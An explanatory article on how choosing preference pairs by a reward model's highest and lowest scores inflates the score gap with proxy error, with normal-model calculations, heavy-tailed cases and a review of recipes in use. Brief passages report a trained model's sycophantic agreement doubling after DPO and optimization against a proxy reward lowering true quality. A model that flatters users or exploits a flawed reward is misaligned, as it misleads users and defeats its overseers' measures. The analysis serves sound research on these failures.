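# The winner's curse in preference pairs chosen by a reward model's highest and lowest scores

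## How preference pairs are built from a reward model's highest and lowest scores

Each item in a preference dataset pairs a chosen response to a prompt, which training should make more likely, with a rejected response, which training should make less likely. People can judge which response is better, but a common method uses a reward model, which is trained on human or AI preferences to give a response a numerical score. The developer samples n responses to a prompt and scores each one with the reward model. The highest-scored response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scored becomes the rejected one, forming a best-versus-worst pair.

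The reward model's scores are only estimates of quality, so picking the highest-scored response is subject to the winner's curse. This term from auctions describes how an option picked for its high estimate tends to be worth less than that estimate. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because the error is favourable, and picking the highest estimate selects for both. For the same reason, the lowest-scored response tends to be better than its score. Both errors make the two responses look further apart in quality than they are.

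### From a prompt to a training pair

Post-training is the work that follows a model's first long training on text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into instruction fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Building preference pairs is part of preference fine-tuning and usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions.

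Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used the version that later work started from. They took prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. For each prompt, the model they meant to train, either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote five responses at a temperature of 0.8 (temperature controls how much the samples vary). Using the model's own responses kept the training text close to what the model already writes. PairRM, a ready-made ranking model, then scored the five. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, and the other three went unused. They then trained the model on the pairs, both with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement-learning step, and with several rival methods, including their own.

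Using five samples per prompt became common. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, also start from n = 5 and call pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest the conventional practice. They then increased the number to 200 samples per prompt and found that the extra samples did not keep helping. The rejected response does not have to be the worst one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, compare best-versus-worst pairs with best-versus-random pairs, in which the rejected response is drawn at random from the n − 1 that did not win. The two methods are the same when n = 2.

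### Why the score is only a proxy

Developers usually make a reward model by altering the last layer of a language model so that it outputs a single number. They train it on comparisons because people find it hard to give a summary or a turn of dialogue an absolute grade. In the standard set-up, which *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) describes, people see two or more responses and select the one they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952, the probability that one response beats another depends on the difference between their scores. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes the same fitting procedure for both human and algorithmic annotators.

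Since only differences between scores enter the fit, the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 3 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction. Pukdee and colleagues handle this by setting the average to zero. Scores for the same prompt can still be compared, which is all that building pairs requires.

Let q be a response's true quality by the standard the reward model should capture. Let s be its proxy score, the number the reward model gives it. The difference is the proxy error e, so s = q + e. Nobody observes q or e separately.

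Reward model scores contain errors partly because annotators disagree and make mistakes, and partly because the model has to score text unlike anything in its limited set of training comparisons. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the selection problem with a ground-truth reward, but note that developers solve it with an estimated one. They describe the estimate as noisy in general, accurate on tasks close to the reward model's training data, and poor at generalizing beyond them.

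The choice of scorer affects the trained model. Meng and colleagues report significantly better models after they replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. Chen and colleagues also began with five samples per prompt and ArmoRM, then replaced the scores with head-to-head comparisons by a language model. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, rose by 15% for a Llama-3.1 model trained with DPO and by 20% for one trained with SimPO. Because Chen and colleagues changed both the judge and the ranking method, their results don't isolate the effect of noise in the scores.

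### What the DPO loss takes from a pair

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training, the reference model. For each response it takes the probability that the model now gives to that response and divides it by the probability that the reference model gives. The loss falls when this ratio rises for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. For a prompt x with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r:

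loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The reward model's scores determine which response is y_c and which is y_r, but they don't appear in the loss. At the first step the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair. A pair with scores of 9 and 2 therefore starts with the same loss and weight as a pair with scores of 6 and 5. Later, the weights differ according to how far the model has already separated the two responses. The SimPO loss adds a target margin, but it is the same constant for all pairs, so it doesn't reflect the score gap either.

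Only the difference between the two ratios counts, so the chosen responses can become less likely during training even as their margin over the rejected responses grows. Chen and colleagues observed this in a DPO run on Llama-3.1-8B, where the likelihood of the chosen responses fell well below its starting value. "More likely" in the definition of a chosen response therefore has to mean more likely relative to the rejected response.

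A developer who wants the size of the score gap to affect ordinary DPO has to use it when choosing which pairs to keep.

### Recipes in use in 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models still pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and they sample few responses per prompt. Several now take the scores from an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to grade responses. A judge's grade is also a proxy score, and it is usually coarser than a reward model's.

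Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, describe how they built preference pairs for a family of Japanese models. They sampled four responses per prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave each a whole-number grade from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They broke ties at random. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the top grade was above 6 and the two grades differed by at least 2. To limit length bias, they also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

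*LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same rule on a larger scale. A jury of language models scored the candidates, which included ready-made reference responses as well as the model's own. Pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest produced a dataset of about 700,000 conversations. For *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers scored sampled responses to writing prompts with their own reward model and built pairs from the scores. Annotators built the instruction-following pairs by hand.

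Papers from 2026 use the rule routinely, nearly always with a filter. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples five reports per prompt and keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring ones only if the best scores at least 4 and the worst at most 3. *MINT* (2026) gives each candidate two scores, uses the lower one, and discards pairs with a small difference. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) discards ties and pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words.

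*Ministral 3* (2026) builds its pairs differently. During training, the model writes two responses per prompt and a pairwise reward model picks the winner. Choosing between two responses (n = 2) is the mildest selection possible.

A larger departure is to use no scores at all. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes having a stronger model write the chosen response and a weaker model the rejected one, on the reasoning that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. Training on such pairs, with chosen responses from the small model Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, gave slightly better results (by 0.4 points on average) than training on the preference data of Tülu 3, an established open recipe that relied on much stronger models. The Allen Institute for AI adopted the method for *Olmo 3* (2025), with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B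 the rejected ones. *EngGPT2* (2026) draws its pairs from the same two models, and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests how far two models can replace a larger pool.

Olmo 3's instruction-following version combines the two approaches. The team first modernized an older pipeline in which a GPT judge rated responses from many models. The new data averaged 55.4 on nine benchmarks, against 55.5 for the old data. The team suspected that the responses had all become too good to differ much. Always including weak models among the candidates raised the average to 56.3, and then using the worst-rated response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. Strong-versus-weak pairs alone reached 57.6, and combining them with the judge-rated pairs reached 60.4. The gain from 56.3 to 57.4 is small, but it is direct evidence that a more extreme rejected response can help when the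 candidates differ widely in true quality.

Strong-versus-weak pairs avoid selection on a noisy score, but the two models differ in more than quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces one such difference, the tendency to go along with a user's stated view, in the 7B version of Olmo 3. The model's rate of this sycophantic agreement more than doubled in the DPO stage. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less of it than training on the strong-versus-weak pairs alone.

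### Wrong labels and error in the gap

The worry about best-versus-worst pairs contains two questions. One is whether they have more label errors, that is, pairs whose rejected response is truly better than the chosen one. The other is whether more proxy error enters the score gap, which is the chosen response's proxy score minus the rejected one's. An invented example with four responses to one prompt shows how the answers can part:

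| Response | True quality q | Proxy error e | Proxy score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | +1.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 6.5 | −0.5 | 6.0 |
| C | 5.0 | +0.5 | 5.5 |
| D | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 |

Best-versus-worst pairing compares A with D. The label is right because A is truly better than D by 1.5, but the score gap is 4.5, so the other 3.0 is proxy error. If the developer had paired the top two by score, A and B, the score gap would be 1.5 and the label would be wrong, because B is truly the best of the four. But the error in that gap would be smaller, at 2.0.

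The score gap is the true gap plus the difference between the two errors, so a label is wrong only when that difference is larger than the score gap. A pair with a wide score gap is therefore less likely to be mislabeled, but it is also more likely to include errors that raised the top score and lowered the bottom one. When the errors are independent and normally distributed, extreme pairs have fewer wrong labels than randomly matched pairs but more error in the gap. With a minimum-gap filter like that of Liu and colleagues, the remaining pairs have even fewer wrong labels and even more error in the gap.

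Some existing theory addresses neither question. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on best-versus-worst pairs comes close to recovering the true ranking as n grows, but they assume the pairs are selected by true quality. In that case e is zero for every response, so there is no winner's curse.

The DPO loss ignores the size of the score gap, but scoring errors can still affect training when the labels are right, because the model learns from the responses themselves, including whatever features earned them their scores. LLM judges, for example, tend to prefer longer responses. In the judged pairs for *Olmo 3*, before any filtering, about one chosen response in five was at least 538 tokens longer than its rejected partner (a token is a word or part of one). A model trained on such pairs would learn to write longer responses even if every label were correct. The Olmo team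 limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn data, and accepted lower scores on some mathematics benchmarks at that stage to get shorter answers.

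## How much of the selected gap is error when errors are normal

How much of the score gap is error depends on how true quality and proxy error vary among the responses to a prompt. Under the simplest assumption, that the two are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of error in the gap can be calculated exactly. It stays the same however many responses the developer samples. With more responses, the amount of error grows, but wrong labels become rarer.

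Take a single prompt. The true quality q of its responses varies around an average μ with standard deviation σ_q, and the proxy error e varies around zero with standard deviation σ_e. Because the two are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the proxy scores:

σ_s² = σ_q² + σ_e²

Reliability is the fraction of score variance that comes from true quality, λ = σ_q² / σ_s². The scores contain no error when λ is 1, the case Pukdee and colleagues analyze, and are pure noise when λ is 0. The correlation between proxy score and true quality is √λ.

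All of these quantities describe responses to one prompt. An error shared by every response to a prompt does not affect the gap, and neither do differences in quality between prompts. A reward model can therefore track quality well over a whole benchmark, where some prompts get much better answers than others, and still have low reliability among five similar responses from one model.

### Order statistics and their concomitants

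The n scores, sorted from lowest to highest, are called order statistics and written s_(1) to s_(n). A best-versus-worst pair consists of the responses with scores s_(1) and s_(n), whose true qualities need not be in the same order as their scores. The true quality of the top-scored response is written q_[n] and is called the concomitant of s_(n).

The statistician H. A. David introduced the name. His report to the US Army Research Office, which had funded the work, described two main applications (David, 1978, *Order Statistics and Nonparametric Statistics*). The first is ranking many items on a cheap measurement to choose the few that get an expensive one that correlates with it. Reward model scores are related to careful human grading in much the same way. The second is predicting a candidate's rank on a later test from their rank on an earlier one.

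### The true quality to expect from a given score

The concomitant of the top score is easy to find once the link between a single score and its true quality is clear. Scaria (2003), in *Concomitants of Order Statistics from Morgenstern Family*, sets out David's normal model, in which the second variable is a straight-line function of the first plus leftover noise. For scores and true quality it becomes:

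q = μ + λ(s − μ) + z

The error in s is uncorrelated with q, so the covariance of q and s is σ_q². Dividing this by the variance of s gives the slope, λ = σ_q² / σ_s². The leftover z is normal with mean zero and variance λσ_e², and it is independent of s.

The expected true quality of a response with score s is therefore μ + λ(s − μ). This is the posterior mean, the best estimate of q after seeing s. The rest of the score's distance from the average, (1 − λ)(s − μ), is expected error. With an average of 0 and λ = 0.5, a response that scores 2 has an expected true quality of 1 and an expected error of 1, and a response that scores −2 has an expected true quality of −1.

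In this model, a score needs no further discount for being the highest of many. The developer chooses by score alone, and z is independent of the scores, so the z attached to the top-scored response is an ordinary draw. A score of 2 implies the same expected error whether it was the best of 5 or the best of 200. The winner's curse arises entirely because the top score tends to be far above the average, where the expected error is large.

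The same step works beyond the normal case. *General Distribution Theory of the Concomitants of Order Statistics* (Yang, 1977) studies samples from any joint distribution of the two variables. In the formula that Scaria takes from Yang's work, the expected concomitant is the expected quality at a given score, averaged over the possible values of the order statistic. In the normal case, the expected quality also rises linearly with the score.

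### The expected gap and its two parts

The remaining ingredient is how far the top score lies above the average. For standard normal draws, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected maximum is κ_n:

κ_n = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. Any of the n draws can be the largest, which accounts for the factor n. That draw has density φ(z) at z, and the other n − 1 draws all fall below z with probability Φ(z)^(n−1). *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula for every rank and evaluates it numerically. It also gives the expected range from lowest to highest, which by symmetry is twice the expected maximum.

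Proxy scores have standard deviation σ_s instead of 1, so the expected score gap is 2κ_nσ_s. A share λ of every score's distance from the average is expected true quality, and the rest is expected error. The expected gap therefore divides as follows:

- true part: 2λκ_nσ_s
- error part: 2(1 − λ)κ_nσ_s

The number of samples affects the expected gap only through κ_n, which multiplies both the real part and the error part. If error makes up 30% of the variance in a reward model's scores, it also makes up 30% of the expected gap between the best and worst responses, whether the pair is chosen from 2 responses or 200. On average, the chosen response is overrated by (1 − λ)κ_nσ_s and the rejected one is underrated by the same amount.

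Quality-control inspectors have long used the same expected range to estimate the standard deviation of a manufacturing process. They take small samples, average the samples' ranges and divide by a tabulated factor. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists the factor for samples of five as 2.326, which is twice κ_5. A developer could likewise divide the average score gap by 2.326 to estimate σ_s.

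That calculation gives no information about λ. Suppose the scores have a variance of 2, which might be half true quality and half error, or 1.6 true quality and 0.4 error. The average score gap at n = 5 is 3.29 in both cases, but the error in it is 1.64 in the first case and 0.66 in the second. The scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, so estimating λ requires other evidence about quality, such as human judgments or a second, independent score.

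### A worked example

Let q and e both have a standard deviation of 1, so that λ is 0.5 and σ_s is √2, about 1.41. The units are then standard deviations of true quality.

| n | κ_n | Expected score gap | True part | Error part | Label error at that gap | Label error over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 21% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.29 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 5% | 8% |
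| 10 | 1.54 | 4.35 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 7.77 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

Going from 5 samples to 200 multiplies both the error in the gap and the true gap by 2.4, so a developer who wants responses that really differ in quality does get them. The growth is slow, however. This increase takes forty times as many samples, and another fortyfold increase, to 8,000, would multiply the gap by only a further 1.4.

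The true gap is also smaller than it would be if q could be observed directly. Pairing the truly best of 200 responses with the truly worst would give a true gap of 5.49, while choosing the pair by score gives 3.88. Scaria describes a measure of this loss that Nagaraja and David proposed for screening procedures. It is the expected quality of the best item selected divided by the expected quality of the best item available. When quality is measured from the average and only one item is selected, this ratio equals √λ, which here is 0.71 for every n.

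The loss can also be measured in ranks. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, studied where an item chosen on one variable ranks on the other. In the worked example, the top-scored response of 5 has an average rank of about 1.8 by true quality, where 1 is best. The top-scored response of 200 has an average rank of about 13. It is still better on average than the top-scored response of 5, and it beats a larger fraction of its competitors, but about a dozen responses in its sample are better.

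### How often the label is wrong

A label is wrong when the true gap is negative. Write D for the score gap. Applying the straight-line formula to each response and subtracting gives:

true gap = λD + (z_c − z_r)

where z_c and z_r are the leftovers for the chosen and rejected responses. Their difference has a variance of 2λσ_e². The true gap therefore varies around λD, and the probability that it falls below zero is:

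P(label error | D) = Φ(−λD / √(2λσ_e²))

With the numbers of the worked example, the square root is 1 and λ is 0.5, so the probability of a wrong label is Φ(−D/2). At n = 5, the average score gap is 3.29. Pairs with that gap have true gaps that average 1.64, with a standard deviation of 1. The label is wrong if the true gap is at least 1.64 standard deviations below its average, which happens 5% of the time. At n = 200, the average score gap is 7.77, and the true gap must be at least 3.88 standard deviations below its average, which happens in about one such pair in 19,000.

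Score gaps vary across prompts, and most wrong labels come from narrow gaps. In York's table, the range of five standard normal draws has a mean of 2.326 and a standard deviation of 0.864, so many prompts have gaps well below average. Averaging over all prompts raises the estimated label error at n = 5 from 5% to about 8%.

When n = 2, the probability that the higher-scoring response is actually worse has a simple formula. For two random responses, the difference in score and the difference in true quality have a correlation of √λ, so these differences have opposite signs with probability arccos(√λ) / π. With λ = 0.5, the angle is 45 degrees out of 180, which gives 25%.

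The shortcut can also be used in reverse to estimate reliability, λ, from a reward model's accuracy on random pairs. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to λ = 0.5, 85% to about 0.79, and 65% to about 0.21. Each pair must contain two responses to the same prompt from the model that will supply the training data. Benchmarks often pair responses from models of very different ability, which makes the comparison easier and the estimate too high. Mistakes by the human judges who define the right answer make the estimate too low.

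When reliability is low, most of the score gap can be error even if few labels are wrong. If σ_e is 2 instead of 1, λ falls to 0.2 and four-fifths of the expected gap is error. At n = 5 the average score gap is 5.20, of which only 1.04 is true, and 21% of pairs with that gap have the wrong label. At n = 200 the average gap is 12.28, of which 2.46 is true. Only 2.6% of pairs with that gap have the wrong label, although 80% of the gap is still error. A spot check at n = 200 that asked people only which response was better would therefore find few wrong labels.

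The formula depends only on D, so it covers other ways of choosing pairs by score. In the worked example, requiring a score gap of at least 4 limits label error to 2.3%, but the expected error in each remaining gap is at least 2. Pairing the highest-scoring of five responses with a random one of the other four, instead of the lowest-scoring, reduces the average score gap to 2.06 and the average error in it from 1.64 to 1.03, but raises label error over all pairs from 8% to about 20%. In both cases, the expected error is half the score gap.

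Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, reach a similar conclusion about labels without assuming normality. They train reward models on best-versus-worst pairs, and they assume that the base model's estimate of the probability that one response beats another is never off by more than ε. They prove that the probability that a pair has the right label becomes at least 1 − 2ε as n grows. If the sample eventually contains a pair whose true winner is almost certain, the base model's estimate for that pair is at least about 1 − ε. The selected pair has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high, but its true probability can be lower than that estimate by another ε.

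With ε = 0.1, the guarantee is 80%. Pace and colleagues list low noise among the advantages of such data. Their theorem supports this for labels but doesn't limit the error in the score gap. Its assumption is also demanding, because it must hold for every pair of responses, including odd ones that appear only in a large sample.

Even with perfect scores, a larger n is not necessarily better just because it produces fewer wrong labels. Pukdee and colleagues find that a larger n widens the difference within each pair but leaves fewer comparisons among middling responses, so the data connect the responses less well. They recommend a larger n when preference labels are scarce and a smaller n when generating responses is the main constraint.

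### Why √(2 ln n) is too high

Many calculations replace κ_n with √(2 ln n), which needs no table or integral. As Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, presents it, this is an upper bound on the expected maximum. The bound takes a few lines to derive. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest draw can't exceed the sum of the exponentials of t times each of the n draws. Each term in that sum has an expected value of exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives:

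κ_n ≤ (ln n) / t + t / 2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n).

The bound √(2 ln n) is loose because the sum includes every draw, although only the largest matters, and with few draws the others make up a good part of it. At n = 2 the bound is 1.18, more than twice the true value of 0.56. At n = 5 it is 1.79 against 1.16, an excess of 54%. The excess falls to 19% at n = 200 and about 8% at a million. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, in *Sharp fixed n bounds and asymptotic expansions*, advise against using √(2 ln n) as an approximation unless n is "fantastically large".

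For preference pairs, the mistake matters most at n = 5, the number developers commonly use. With the bound, the expected score gap in the worked example would be 5.07 instead of 3.29, and the error in it would be 2.54 instead of 1.64. The bound also understates how much the error grows with sample size. Between n = 5 and n = 200, the bound grows by a factor of 1.8, while κ_n grows by a factor of 2.4.

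*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a better shortcut, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for sample sizes from 2 to 100 million. It yields 1.17 at n = 5 and 2.74 at n = 200, both within 1% of the exact values.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use the same algebra to predict how much a flock will improve. Scaria's example is a farmer who ranks rams and keeps the best for breeding, in the hope of better wool from their offspring. The selected animals exceed the flock's average by an amount that breeders call the selection differential, S. Part of that advantage comes from genes and part from luck, such as good pasture, which the offspring do not inherit. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation that the animals can pass on. The expected improvement in the offspring, R, is:

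R = h²S

If the selected parents produce 2 kilograms more wool than average and heritability is 0.4, the farmer can expect an extra 0.8 kilograms from the offspring. For the top-scored response, S is κ_nσ_s, heritability is λ, and R is the response's expected advantage in true quality. Applying the same equation to the lowest-scored response gives the other half of the true gap. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses this equation and a similar normal model for language models that rewrite their own instructions.

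Breeders can estimate heritability from the selection itself by weighing the wool of the next generation and comparing the improvement with the selection differential. Constructing a preference pair doesn't provide this second measurement, so developers of preference data have only the scores that determined the selection unless someone grades the selected responses again.

### What the result assumes

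The constant share of error depends on independence, equal error variance, and normality of both true quality and error. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with independent normal errors, expected true quality rises with the score at a rate equal to the variance of q among responses with that score, divided by the variance of the error. This rate is never negative, so independent normal errors are enough to ensure that expected true quality doesn't fall as the score rises. If q is normal too, the rate is λ at every score, and the share of error is constant.

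If true quality has a ceiling, the share of error rises towards 100% as n grows, even when the errors are normal. An answer to an arithmetic problem, for example, is right or wrong, so the true gap can't exceed 1, while the gap between normally distributed scores keeps widening. Coarse scores, such as an LLM judge's whole-number grades, break the normality assumption in another way, because the choice among tied responses is random.

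The reward model's error has to be independent of true quality within each response, and both have to be independent between responses. A reward model that overrates long answers violates the first condition whenever longer answers are also truly better or worse. Near-copies of the same answer violate the second because they share their quality and most of their error. Five samples that include two near-copies therefore behave more like four, which narrows the gap between the highest and lowest scores but doesn't change the share of that gap that is error.

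Equal error variance means that the reward model is as accurate on unusual responses as on typical ones. This assumption matters more as n grows, because the highest of 200 scores is more likely to belong to an unusual response than the highest of 5. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports experiments on mathematics problems in which the top-scored answer became less accurate once the sample was large enough, whereas under the normal model its expected quality would have kept rising. The paper attributes the decline to reward models scoring atypical responses inaccurately, which is a reason to doubt that the error variance is equal.

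## What changes when errors are heavy-tailed or uneven across responses

If errors are normal and have the same variance for every response, error makes up the same share of the score gap at every n. That share can rise with n if errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which makes very large errors more common, or if the reward model scores some kinds of response less accurately than others. In either case the true gap can stop growing, or shrink towards zero, while the score gap keeps widening.

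### The calibration curve

Gui and colleagues study both heavy-tailed and uneven errors for best-of-n, which keeps only the top-scored response. They describe each possible response to a prompt by its quantile u, the fraction of responses with a lower proxy score. The calibration curve, Q(u), is the average true quality of responses at quantile u. The curve never falls if the reward model orders responses perfectly, and it is flat at the prompt's average quality, μ, if the scores are pure noise.

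By the argument that gave the formula for κ_n, the highest of n scores has density n u^(n−1) at quantile u. The expected true quality of the top-scored response is therefore:

V_n = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

This formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so stretching or squeezing their scale doesn't change the result. The part of the curve that matters depends on n. Half of the time, the top-scored response lies above the 87th percentile at n = 5 and above the 99.7th at n = 200. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores therefore has little effect at n = 5 and a large effect at n = 200, and it would barely change a benchmark that averages over all responses.

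An extra sample changes the outcome only if it beats the best one so far. The expected change is:

V_(n+1) − V_n = ∫ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u)

The term u^n is the probability that the first n responses all fall below quantile u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new one lands above it. More samples always help if Q rises everywhere, and they can hurt only if Q falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues prove that V_n never changes direction more often than Q does.

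### Three kinds of error tail

The top end of the curve depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In the simplest case, half the answers are right (q = 1), half are wrong (q = 0), and errors are independent of quality. A score of s then comes from either a right answer with an error of s − 1 or a wrong answer with an error of s. If p is the error density, the odds that the answer is right are p(s − 1) / p(s).

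With normal errors of standard deviation 1, these odds are exp(s − ½) at a score of s, which grows without limit. Laplace errors have tails that fall exponentially, and with scale 1 the odds are about 2.7 at every score above 1. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has much heavier tails. An error of 50 is then almost as likely as an error of 49, so a score of 50 gives almost no evidence about whether the answer is right.

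| Score s | Right answers, normal errors | Right answers, Laplace errors | Right answers, t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | 100% | 73% | 52% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for any bounded true quality. As n grows, the quality of the top-scored response approaches the best possible if errors are normal, rises to a plateau between the average and the best if they are Laplace, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, some finite n is therefore best if selection helps at all. For right-or-wrong answers and t-distributed errors with 3 degrees of freedom, the best n is 11, whether the scale of the errors is 1 or 3. With 1 degree of freedom it is 5, and with 5 degrees it is between 22 and 24.

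Even a few heavy-tailed errors are enough to eventually lower the expected quality of the selected response as n grows. Suppose the reward model badly misjudges one response in a thousand. At n = 5, these errors can change that expected quality by at most 0.5% of the range from worst to best. At n = 200, the limit is 18%. A test that stops at n = 32 therefore can't rule out a decline at larger n.

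### When the size of the error depends on quality

The errors don't need heavy tails to cause this damage. Gui and colleagues also analyze normal errors whose standard deviation, σ(q), varies with true quality. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of a score s from a response of quality q is:

−(s − q)² / 2σ(q)² − log σ(q)

For an extreme score, the largest term is −s² / 2σ(q)². True quality q affects this term only through the error size σ(q), so an extreme score most likely comes from the kind of response with the largest errors. As n grows, the expected quality of the top-scored response approaches the quality of that kind. If those responses are poor, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking a response at random.

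Gui and colleagues simulated this case with errors that shrink as quality rises. When scores and quality had a correlation of 0.5, the quality of the top-scored response peaked at n = 4. By n = 512 it had fallen by 1.94 standard deviations of true quality, to below the average. When the correlation was 0.8, the decline began after n = 32, even though the simulated reward model ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. Good average accuracy therefore did not prevent the decline.

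### From the top score to pairs

Gui and colleagues stop at the top score. The extension to best-versus-worst pairs is not in their paper, but it takes only one more step. By the same reasoning as before, the lowest of n scores has density n(1 − u)^(n−1) at quantile u. Subtracting the expected quality of the rejected response from that of the chosen one gives:

true gap = ∫ Q(u) n [u^(n−1) − (1 − u)^(n−1)] du

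For example, if the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, the true gap is (n − 1) / (n + 1), or 0.67 at n = 5.

The weight in square brackets is positive above the median, negative below it, and equal in size at equal distances from it. The true gap is therefore a weighted average of Q(u) − Q(1 − u), the difference in quality between points equally far above and below the median. This gap can be small even if the curve is far from flat. For example, a curve that peaks in the middle and falls on both sides produces pairs whose two responses are about equally good.

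Adding a sample changes the true gap by:

∫ u(1 − u) [u^(n−1) + (1 − u)^(n−1)] dQ(u)

The true gap can therefore keep growing for a while after the curve turns down at the top. The chosen responses get worse, but if the curve still rises steeply at the bottom, the rejected ones get worse faster.

When the errors are symmetric, the three kinds of tail affect both the chosen and the rejected response. With normal errors, the chosen response approaches the best possible quality and the rejected one approaches the worst as n grows, so the true gap approaches the full range. With Laplace errors of scale 1 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 73% of extreme high scores and 27% of extreme low scores belong to right answers, so the true gap levels off at 0.46 even though the score gap grows without limit. With heavy tails, both responses return to average quality and the true gap shrinks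 to zero. For t errors with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the true gap is 0.41 at n = 5, peaks at 0.45 at n = 11, and falls to 0.27 at n = 200.

### A mix of two kinds of response

Uneven error variance is a greater threat at small n. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are type A, with quality 1 and normal errors of standard deviation 1. The other half are type B, with quality 0 and errors of standard deviation 3. Type B might be programs that look polished but don't work, which the reward model sometimes scores very high and sometimes scores low.

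A type A response needs an error of 3 to score 4, which is three of its standard deviations. A type B response needs an error of 4, which is only 1.33 of its standard deviations. About 92.5% of the responses that score 4 are therefore type B. At a score of −4, type A would need an error five standard deviations below zero, and more than 99.99% of the responses with that score are type B. The calibration curve is an arch that peaks near the 60th percentile, where about 76% of responses are type A, and falls to zero at both ends.

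| n | Type A among chosen | Type A among rejected | True gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 0.12 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 45% | 22% | 0.23 | 5.18 |
| 10 | 29% | 8% | 0.21 | 7.23 |
| 50 | 2.4% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 11.77 |
| 200 | 0.02% | almost none | 0.0002 | 15.04 |

At n = 5, the chosen responses are already worse than random ones, half of which are type A. The pairs still have a positive true gap because the rejected responses are even worse. The true gap is largest at n = 6 and then collapses. At n = 200, both responses in nearly every pair are type B, and their scores differ by 15 points on average.

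The reliability of these scores is 0.048, so the normal formula attributes 4.8% of the score gap to true quality at every n. That is close to the actual shares of 5.1% at n = 2 and 4.4% at n = 5, but at n = 200 the formula predicts a true gap of 0.72, several thousand times the actual gap.

In most of these pairs at n = 200, neither response is better, so the label is rarely wrong but carries no information about quality. If a spot check forced people to pick the better response, they would agree with the labels about half the time. A spot check that allowed ties would reveal the problem directly.

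Reversing the two qualities gives a case where best-of-n experiments would miss the problem. Suppose the type with the large errors has quality 1 and the other type has quality 0. The high-quality type could be unconventional but excellent answers, which the reward model sometimes scores much too high and sometimes much too low. The proportion of good responses among the chosen ones rises from 56% at n = 2 to 78% at n = 5 and nearly 100% at n = 200. But the proportion among the rejected responses rises too, and the true gap is the same as in the table at every n. Someone who tested the reward model only by best-of-n would conclude that n = 200 was an excellent setting for building pairs.

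### Over-optimization in earlier work

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) first measured this kind of decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To make true quality observable, they defined it as the score of one "gold" reward model, then optimized against imperfect proxies for that score. Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, pushing the proxy score far enough lowered the gold score. The experiments show that a decline can happen, but a gold reward model's faults may not resemble those of human judgment.

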